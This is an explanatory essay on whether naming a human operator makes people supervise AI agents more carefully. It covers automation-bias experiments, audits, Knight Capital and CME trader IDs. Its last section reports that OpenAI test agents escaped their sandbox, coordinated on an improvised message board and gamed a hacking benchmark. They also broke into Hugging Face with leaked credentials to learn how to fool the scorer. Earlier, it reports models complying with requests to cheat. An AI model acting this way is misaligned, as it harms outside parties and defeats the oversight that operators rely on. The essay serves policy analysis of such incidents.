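Lawyers who file fake citations may differ from careful lawyers in workload, training and luck, so court records can't isolate the effect of having to answer for one's work. Researchers can isolate it in an experiment by telling some randomly chosen participants that they will have to answer for what they do. Psychologists have run such experiments since at least the 1980s, and in the 1990s some began to test people who use automated aids. The later experiments test whether accountability makes people check a machine's suggestions before accepting them, though they did not involve agents that act on strangers.

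### Automation bias in simulated flight

Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine too readily, as Steven Schwartz did with ChatGPT. It can lead to an omission error, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not report it, or a commission error, in which someone follows a machine's wrong instruction even though better information contradicts it.

Skitka measured how strong the habit is in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students worked through simulated flights, pressing buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18.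 The aid also made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average.

The students did not think the aid was infallible. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it. Someone who follows such an aid blindly usually does well, and an operator who leaves a good agent alone probably does too.

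Accountability can reduce automation bias. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a similar task and made some of them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer omission and commission errors than students who weren't accountable.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates performed a simulated combat identification task with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless the experimenters had made them accountable. If the students were divided evenly among the four combinations of accountability and reliability, each group had only 13 people, so the result is weak.

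### Airline pilots

The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier and co-authors (1998) made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulator, but this had no significant effect. In a post hoc analysis, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier and colleagues, 1996) had described the same pattern among students and commercial pilots.

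A conscientious pilot may feel accountable and also check the instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. This pattern could reflect such differences between pilots, since their feelings of accountability were not randomly assigned, although Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) attribute it to accountability in their title, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. The 1998 study avoided this problem by using random assignment, and the effect did not appear.

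Still, that doesn't prove accountability is useless for professionals. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and a regulator, and a crash on a real flight would kill them, so an experimenter's instruction can't add much. It might add more for someone like Andrew, who had probably never thought he was answerable for what a booking assistant did.

Some of the pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. An investigator who traced a mistake to one of these pilots and asked what the pilot had checked would have received an honest but wrong answer. Logs of what an operator opened and read would be better evidence of supervision than the operator's own account.

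### A legal duty and a warning

In *Check the box!* (*Frontiers in Psychology*, 2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues compared two ways of getting people to check software's ratings of job applicants. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants rated on a dashboard. The researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential qualification, and one had a low rating because the software had missed an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

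All the participants read basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems made errors and that they should check the ratings. Another group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The results for the first job were:

| Group | Checked because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | Detailed pages opened | Correct choices out of 5 |
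|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 2.64 | 8.3 | 4.10 |
| Warned about errors | 2.70 | 15.2 | 4.39 |
| Told they were responsible | 3.50 | 10.5 | 4.16 |

The warning nearly doubled the number of detailed pages people opened, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Telling people they were responsible made them feel more responsible but did not significantly increase how much they checked.

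This result gives little support to the idea that reminding people of their legal duty makes them supervise more, but the experiment was too small to show whether it does. The responsible group opened 2.15 more pages than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more. That range includes the 6.9 extra pages that the warning produced, so responsibility might have worked as well as the warning.

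Across all 93 participants, those who opened more pages and spent longer on them tended to choose better applicants. The warning led to more checking, but the three groups' scores did not differ significantly. Every group averaged above four out of five, which left little room for improvement. For the second job, the warned group's extra checking was significant only for transcripts of chatbot interviews, which contained none of the planted errors.

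Kupfer and colleagues also describe an earlier flight experiment in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, much as a second lawyer's signature added little in the Oregon winery case. Participants who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it.

### Answering for the procedure or for the result

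Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people may perform better when they answer for how they reached a decision (process accountability) than when they answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Under process accountability, an operator is held responsible for failing to review the agent's work even if nothing went wrong, whereas under outcome accountability the operator is held responsible only if the agent does harm.

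An operator who answers only for outcomes, and who expects no harm, has no reason to review the agent's actions. Process accountability can give them one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an employer inspects one action in 20 and deducts $100 from the operator's pay for each inspected action the operator had not reviewed. Skipping a $2 review then costs the operator $5 on average, so they review even if they believe the agent never errs.

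Process accountability can also produce inattentive reviews. An operator who has to show that they opened each plan can click "approve" without reading it. Process accountability works only if someone can tell a careful review from a quick one, which is harder than checking whether a review took place.

In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock write that accountability is most likely to make people think carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and has views they can't guess. A public record linking an agent to its operator meets few of these conditions. It lets an audience find the operator after the agent has caused harm, and that audience may be an angry crowd, as MJ Rathbun's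 operator could have expected.

But the distinction between process and outcome can't explain all the results. The students in the 2000 experiment improved even though they answered for outcomes, namely their accuracy and overall performance. The responsible group in the recruitment experiment expected questions about their reasoning, which sounds like process accountability, but their checking did not significantly improve.

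Whether people expected errors seems a better explanation. The students in Skitka's NASA study knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were reliable. If the students in the 2000 experiment knew this too, accountability gave them a reason to check the aid against gauges they already trusted. In the recruitment experiment, people who were told they were responsible were no more aware of possible errors than the control group (both averaged 3.00 out of 5, compared with 4.03 for the warned group). In the deterrence formula, responsibility raises the loss a person expects if an error occurs, and a warning raises their estimate of how likely an error is. A reminder of responsibility therefore achieves little if they think the chance of an error is close to zero.

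Kupfer and colleagues did not include a group that received both messages, which would have been the best test of whether attribution and warnings work better together.

### Tests with generative AI

Most of this research predates chatbots, but *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 participants, including one with 160 service workers, on why employees fail to check text from generative AI. People with little accountability for monitoring the output became more complacent and more often confirmed false information. Complex tasks and heavy workloads made this worse. That matters for agents because people tend to give them long tasks while doing something else.

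Le and Kunz also found that outcome accountability weakened the link between complacency and a tendency to follow wrong output, which is another reason not to dismiss this kind of accountability. But some of their measures concern what people are inclined or willing to do, and someone who says they would check an AI's answer may not do so when busy.

"Monitoring accountability" means answering for whether one checked, which is also more specific than having one's name attached to an agent. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that tests the proposals directly. Such an experiment would let people use agents that can inconvenience strangers, randomly attach some operators' names to their agents, and count how often each group reviews or stops its agents.

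### Cheating through a machine

In the experiments described so far, participants had no reason to want the machine to make mistakes. But operators sometimes gain when an agent cuts corners, and in those cases they may not ask it to work honestly.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, studied this with dice. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report paid 35 cents and ten false sixes paid 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or gave the job to a simple program. In the second, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and about half of those who had the option did. The results were almost the same in both:

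| How people reported or delegated | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat with the rules, a person had to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6", but with the dial they could ask for profit and leave the false reporting to the program. Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial makes cheating feel less wrong, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. It also gives them deniability, since they never told the program to lie.

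The 15% figure probably exaggerates how many people decided to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. Some may have thought a middle setting was a reasonable compromise. But operators can also ask for dishonest work unintentionally, by telling an agent to get results without thinking about what that might involve.

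The researchers could see the true roll and the participant's choice in every condition, yet honesty fell from 95% to 15% as the instructions became vaguer. This suggests that how people give instructions can make a large difference to honesty even when the record is equally good. The participants faced no penalty, so the experiment doesn't test whether a traceable operator who might be penalized would behave better.

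### What the instruction reveals

In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. The writers classified 25% of the instructions as asking for some cheating, while outside raters classified 40% that way. Nearly all of the disagreement was about partial cheating, which the writers saw in 10% of the instructions and the raters in 25%.

Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". People could disagree about whether this was a request to cheat, even with a perfect record of who wrote it and what it said. Participants may have played down what they wanted, or the raters may have been too suspicious. A court would have the same difficulty inferring an operator's intent from a similar message.

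In a supplementary experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports, and they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. An operator who picks an agent for its reputation for getting refunds may never write down a questionable instruction, which leaves even less to interpret.

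Human agents can also refuse. When participants asked for full cheating, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing lost them money. AI models complied about 60% to 95% of the time. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. A clear prohibition at the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, but someone has to know in advance what to prohibit.

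Participants did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. The dice task showed no significant difference. In another task, participants reported earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, so cheating cost the charity money. They wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%. Other research is mixed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as often when dealing with a machine as with a person, but judging by its title, the paper itself found more cooperation when people delegated decisions about a shared risk.

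Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance. Confirmation prompts would make ignorance harder to claim and give operators a chance to refuse. If Andrew had approved a plan to "cancel another member's reservation", the record would have shown what he agreed to as well as who he was.

### Naming the auditor

The closest real test of naming a person when a company is already accountable comes from accounting. Listed companies hire audit firms to examine their accounts, and one person, the engagement partner, leads each audit. The firm signs the report and can face lawsuits and regulatory action if it is careless. Some countries have also required the partner to be named, hoping that partners would take more care.

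Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied British companies before and after the UK began requiring audit partners to sign reports in their own names. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, a later paper on the American rule, summarises the improvements they found. Companies made fewer unusual accounting adjustments that managers can use to flatter profits, and they were less likely to meet an earnings target. Audit fees also rose, which could mean that partners did more work or charged more for the added personal risk.

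Something other than the rule, such as the financial crisis, might have changed British accounts in the same years. Carcello and Li therefore compared the British companies with similar companies in the United States and other European countries. The comparisons generally supported an improvement in the UK. They help to rule out worldwide causes, but not changes that affected only British companies.

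*Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (2017) compared British companies with companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, chosen because those countries had adopted the rule at least two years earlier. After Britain began requiring the signature, the number of analysts following British companies rose relative to that group. This suggests that outsiders found the signature useful, but it does not show that audits became more careful.

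In the Netherlands, by contrast, audit quality did not change substantially on any of several measures after the country adopted its own signature rule. *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner* compared Dutch companies before and after the rule with companies in Britain, which was not adopting one at the time.

In 2017, the United States began requiring audit firms to disclose the name of the partner in charge of each audit. Under Rule 3211, firms report the name to their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), within 35 days of the audit report's release, according to CFO Dive. The filing is public, but the partner doesn't have to sign the audit report personally.

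Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, tested the rule by comparing changes over time in companies it covered and companies it did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the changes that would have happened anyway, provided that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. One comparison group had released their reports before 31 January 2017, just early enough to avoid the requirement (Virginia Tech, *Sarah Stein's Research Casts Doubt on Value of PCAOB Regulation*), and another had already disclosed their partners' names.

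Cunningham and colleagues could not detect a significant change in audit quality from the rule, though they warned that this was early evidence. Any immediate effect appeared only with certain measures, comparison groups or kinds of companies.

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose significantly in the rule's first year, and that audits finished sooner. They followed companies over time, without the separate comparison groups that Cunningham and colleagues used. If audits were already improving, that improvement would look like an effect of the rule, so Cunningham and colleagues' weaker finding is more persuasive.

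### Why naming might work in one country and not another

The British rule was probably a stronger treatment, because signing a report is more personal than being named on a form that the firm files weeks later. Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* quotes Carcello and Li's argument that greater accountability may lead partners and their teams to do more work. That seems more likely if the partner has to think about the signature before the audit ends.

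Opponents of the American rule had argued that it would not affect audit quality because partners already faced strict internal controls and outside oversight, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024). The firm and the regulator had the most power to punish the partner. The firm already knew who led the audit, and the regulator could find out, so publishing the name would hardly raise the chance of a penalty in the deterrence formula. *Audit Partner Style* also doubts whether findings from other countries, some with different legal systems, apply to American auditors.

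In *Audit Partner Identification*, Deng, Kim and Ye built an economic model in which audit partners cut their fees aggressively to advance their careers once their names are public. They offer this as one reason the studies disagree. A partner who charges too little has less money to spend on checking the work, so naming partners can reduce the care it is supposed to encourage.

Researchers in all of these studies couldn't see how carefully an audit partner worked, so they inferred it from the company's accounts. A company can have odd accounts even when its auditor is careful, so these studies could easily miss a small improvement in care.

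The audit studies apply best to a company that already answers for its AI agents and must now also name an employee. They give some reason to expect more care if that person must sign before the agent acts, and less reason if the company only adds a name to a database. They don't apply well to someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who had no firm to answer for the agent and whom nobody could identify.

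### When a fine becomes a price

The participants in these studies mostly faced questions or publicity, while liability would make operators pay. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini showed how a fine can backfire. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever a parent arrived late. After four weeks of counting late pick-ups, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks, with no such increase at the four centres without a fine.

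The teachers knew which parents were late both before and after the fine, so attribution was perfect throughout. The fine changed lateness from an imposition on the teacher into a service with a price, and a parent who paid could feel that the matter was settled. Late pick-ups stayed at the higher level after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve guilt. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. They learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild. Removing the fine did not restore their uncertainty, which would explain why they kept coming late. The results fit both this explanation and a change in social norms.

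The fine was also very low. It was less than parents would have paid a babysitter for an hour, and monthly fees were around 1,400 shekels. A fine of 200 shekels might well have made parents arrive by closing time. Small charges do sometimes work. After England introduced a 5p charge for plastic bags in 2015, their use at the large supermarkets fell by more than 80%. The day-care study is good evidence that a fine can increase the behaviour it penalises, but it covered only ten centres in one city and doesn't show that fines usually do.

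A small, predictable penalty could backfire with AI agents if it applies to harm that operators now avoid partly out of decency. If a gym charged $10 whenever an agent cancelled the wrong person's reservation, some members might accept the risk and let their agents try. A penalty that covered that person's loss and allowed the gym to suspend repeat offenders would be harder to treat as a convenience fee. But the parents in Haifa knew when they were running late and could decide whether the extra time was worth 10 shekels, whereas Andrew never had the chance to make that choice about the cancellation.

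## Knight Capital and the certification of trading systems

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of faulty automated trading on 1 August 2012. The software was an ordinary program rather than an AI agent, but like an agent, it acted without a person approving each step. Every broker trades under an identifier that the market assigns, and is legally responsible for everything done under it. Knight also bore most of the loss itself, so it had about as strong a reason to supervise its software as any operator could have.

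### The morning of 1 August 2012

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). At the time, Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to exchanges.

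The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written code for it. The code reused a setting that had once switched on a feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded, and didn't retest the feature. From then on, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete.

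Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

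After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept trading for customers whose orders Knight had already filled. Staff looked for the fault while the system went on sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own. Its own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). It later merged with Getco, a rival that had helped to rescue it. The SEC's $12 million penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss.

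In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some people outside the firm got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones. The penalty went to the US Treasury rather than to those who got worse prices.

### The Market Access Rule

Knight had broken a rule that the SEC wrote to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to have automatic controls that check orders before they reach the market. The controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset financial limit. They must also reject orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones. Each year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they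 comply.

Brokers' behaviour before the rule is evidence of how attribution affects care. Some brokers let customers such as hedge funds trade under the broker's identifier without passing through any of its checks, a practice known as naked access. One estimate put it at 38% of trading volume in American shares. These brokers allowed unchecked trading even though they were already easy to identify and legally responsible for the trades. Other brokers refused to offer naked access because of the risk, so liability made some of them careful, but the SEC worried that competition would push them into offering it too.

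The SEC estimated that compliance would take the average broker about 175 hours of work and $20,500 in equipment and software a year. Some firms thought these estimates were far too low, and one said suitable systems would cost more than $2 million a year. Even at $2 million a year, Knight would have recovered the cost of the controls if they prevented one $460 million loss every 230 years.

Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, found that the checks required by the SEC's Market Access Rule slowed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Trading then became cheaper for other investors, but this doesn't show whether brokers made fewer errors. Many brokers still failed to comply with the rule. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, put the fines in its first decade at about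 $80 million.

### What the chief executive signed

The SEC wanted the most senior person at each broker to take responsibility for the controls, and hoped this would get business and compliance staff to talk to each other. It expected the certification to take about five hours of the chief executive's time each year. One critic objected that chief executives are unlikely to be experts in computerised controls. The SEC replied that specialists would do most of the work and the chief executive would review it.

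In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified in writing that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls actually complied. The SEC found that the omission was an unintentional drafting error that he hadn't noticed. He had received a report with certifications from eight senior employees, which contained a similar error. All nine believed that Knight was complying.

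Correct wording in the certification would probably have changed nothing, since the chief executive would have signed that too. The problem was that the staff whose reviews supported it had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The written description of the controls also still omitted important systems when the chief executive signed, and he knew that revisions were pending. He can fairly be criticised for signing anyway, but he had no particular reason to suspect a disused feature on one server.

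Requiring a personal signature could still make a company more careful, even when it already stands to lose hundreds of millions of dollars. That loss falls mainly on shareholders, while the manager who decides whether to pay for a second check may lose a bonus or a job at most. Making that manager answerable would bring their interests closer to the company's. But the SEC brought its case against the company alone, so Knight is weak evidence about how executives would behave if they expected to be penalized personally. As with audit partners, the effect of a signature probably depends largely on whether the person has to do anything specific before signing.

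### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Hardly anyone could have predicted the exact fault, because it required an abandoned feature, a counter that someone had moved seven years earlier, a reused setting and a missed server.

But runaway orders were a familiar danger. When the SEC adopted the rule, it gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC also listed real incidents, including one in 2008 when mistaken orders sent Google's shares down by as much as 93%.

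Knight had its own warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set prices in the real market and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Some of the missing precautions would have taken little effort. A second technician could have confirmed that all eight servers had the new code. A program could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. These checks are easier to think of after an accident, and a large broker has many components that could fail. A cap on total exposure avoids much of this difficulty because nobody has to guess which component will fail.

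Confusion also contributed. Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because it was in an account that collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool didn't show the account's limit or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's employees didn't need to understand the cause of the faulty orders to disconnect SMARS, the firm's order router, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so. An employee who disconnected it over a false alarm would have had to explain why customers' orders had stopped. Having to answer for that decision may therefore have made employees hesitate, although the SEC did not report that anyone held back for this reason.

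The confusion helps explain why the trading lasted 45 minutes, but the absence of an automatic limit better explains how it could become so expensive. In the deterrence formula, Knight's chance of bearing its own trading loss was close to 100%, and the possible loss was enormous. But Knight underestimated the chance of the harm, and putting another name on the system would not have corrected that estimate.

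### What a hard limit would have done

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The table shows the estimated effect of a working cap, assuming that the positions grew at a steady rate and that the loss was proportional to their size.

| Cap on unwanted positions | Time until trading stops | Approximate loss |
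|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| No cap | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Even a very high cap would have prevented most of the loss. Nobody can read a screen, find the cause and stop the system in one second, however much they personally stand to lose. A cap also works when everyone has misunderstood the problem. Knight knew how to build one, because it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

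A cap set too low blocks legitimate trades, which gives a firm a reason to set it high or leave it disconnected. The Market Access Rule already required automatic limits, and Knight still didn't have one for the firm as a whole. A named person could help make sure that the limit exists and works. It is much easier to say honestly whether trading stops at the limit than whether a whole system of controls is reasonable, because someone can test the limit. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokers' self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certification.

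### Naming the person on shift

Knight's identifier referred to a company. CME Group, which runs four American futures exchanges, also identifies the people who operate an automated system. CME's rules did not apply to Knight's failure, which involved shares, but they are one of the closest existing models for tying an agent's actions to a named human.

CME required an operator ID on every order by 2009, according to CME Group's *Operator ID (“Tag 50 ID”) Required on All CME Globex Orders* (2009). CME Group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020) describes the current system. Each order carries a code for either one person or a team running the automated system together. When a firm has to register a team, it lists the members and their roles, and one of them must be the head trader. If the team changes at the end of a shift, the code must change too.

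At CME, the code must represent whoever is watching the system at that moment. A boss who pays for the system and oversees decisions about it can't be listed as head trader on every shift. One person may run a system for longer than a normal working day, but must be able to show CME an effective way of monitoring it throughout. This is much closer to supervision than attaching an owner's name to everything a program does. At MIAX Futures, by contrast, an identifier can stand for an automated system instead of a person.

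Other traders can't see the codes or the names behind them, but CME's own regulators can ask the clearing member, the firm that stands behind the trades, who was using a given code. The clearing member must answer immediately and keep records for five years. For some pooled accounts, it doesn't hold the names and has to get them from the account holder.

It is hard to tell whether the codes make traders more careful. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices* counted 846 disciplinary notices from 2018 to 2024. Of these, 204 involved spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Another 153 involved a failure to supervise employees, and 88 cited the operator ID rule itself. Evidently some people misbehave even when every order carries a code that can be traced to them.

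As with the lawyers' fake citations, a count of offenders can't show how many others the codes deterred. Notices fell from 158 in 2019 to 68 in 2022, then rose to 125 in 2023, but the codes were compulsory throughout, so their introduction can't explain the changes. The codes more clearly help investigators, who can find out who was in charge of a system when it sent an order.

Besides requiring identification, CME imposes a duty to supervise trading, even on traders who aren't members, according to the National Law Review's *CME Group Clarifies and Emphasizes Duty to Supervise Trading in Its Markets*. In July 2026, CME Group's *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026) also spelled out a ban on recklessly sending data in ways that obstruct CME's systems.

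### Why this is harder on the open internet

CME can require all this because every order on its electronic market passes through one platform, and a clearing member is responsible for the code on each order. It can also ban people from trading. In the same seven years, 320 notices involved temporary bans and 130 involved permanent bans or restrictions on trading. Shares trade in many places, but brokers with direct access to American exchanges have to register with the SEC. The operator of a web agent, by contrast, needs no licence and can switch domains.

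Exchanges can also cancel some mistaken trades, as they did after Google's shares plunged in 2008, but Andrew's agent could not give the stranger back their place.

Trading limits are also easier to write, because much of the danger can be measured in dollars or orders. An agent that cancels one stranger's gym booking would stay below almost any cap on volume. The gym would need to limit permissions instead, so that each account could change only its own bookings. That limit would work even if nobody knew who ran the agent, unless the agent found a way around it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test and into Hugging Face.

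## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI both operated the agents and supplied their models. It had far more to lose than Andrew or the operator of MJ Rathbun, employed security specialists, and kept detailed logs of the agents' actions. If being easy to sue and able to pay damages were enough to make an operator careful, OpenAI should have been careful.

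### The test and the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a weakness in a program and develop a working attack on it. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to each other. Many of the agents had tasks they probably couldn't complete. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

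Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had got each answer, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it.

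Nobody told the agents to attack an outsider. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped to analyse the intrusion thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of the test, and joined it because they thought it would help the other agents cheat.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its network, and downloaded four private code repositories. They used real users' login credentials that had leaked online. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack.

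According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users download. It still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When its staff tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open model on its own machines. The company did not know at that point who had attacked it.

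### What OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts it. The technical report gives the sequence:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | No response described |
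| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test were scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | No new alert described | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Investigated, then stopped the test |

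On 27 June, somebody looked at the problem and let the test run. The responders also found the message board that day, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not realize that it existed or that it was important when they dealt with the outage a week later. As with the Butler Snow lawyers, several people each knew part of what was wrong.

OpenAI already offered its customers better supervision of agents. In one product, a second model can review risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI later tested that reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says that a monitor it has since introduced, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

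Those tests probably overstate how well the tools work, because OpenAI ran them on an attack it already understood. OpenAI also had a good reason to leave some safeguards off, since it couldn't measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do it. But a monitor that only alerts staff would not have interfered with the measurement. In terms of the deterrence formula, this kind of review was feasible for OpenAI and would probably have reduced the harm.

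Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues worked unpaid on its premises for six days, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for deeper independent investigations of such incidents, which might take weeks or months.

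### How long attribution took

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had broken into the company's own research systems. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

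This was partly luck, because the break-in at OpenAI that set off the alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, its staff might have continued to see the company as a possible victim.

Signed web requests would not have helped much. OpenAI had no reason to give a signing key to agents it meant to keep off the internet, and the agents acted through other people's accounts and servers, so a signature on those requests would have pointed to the wrong people. Searching the model vendor's logs might have worked, but only if someone had thought to ask OpenAI.

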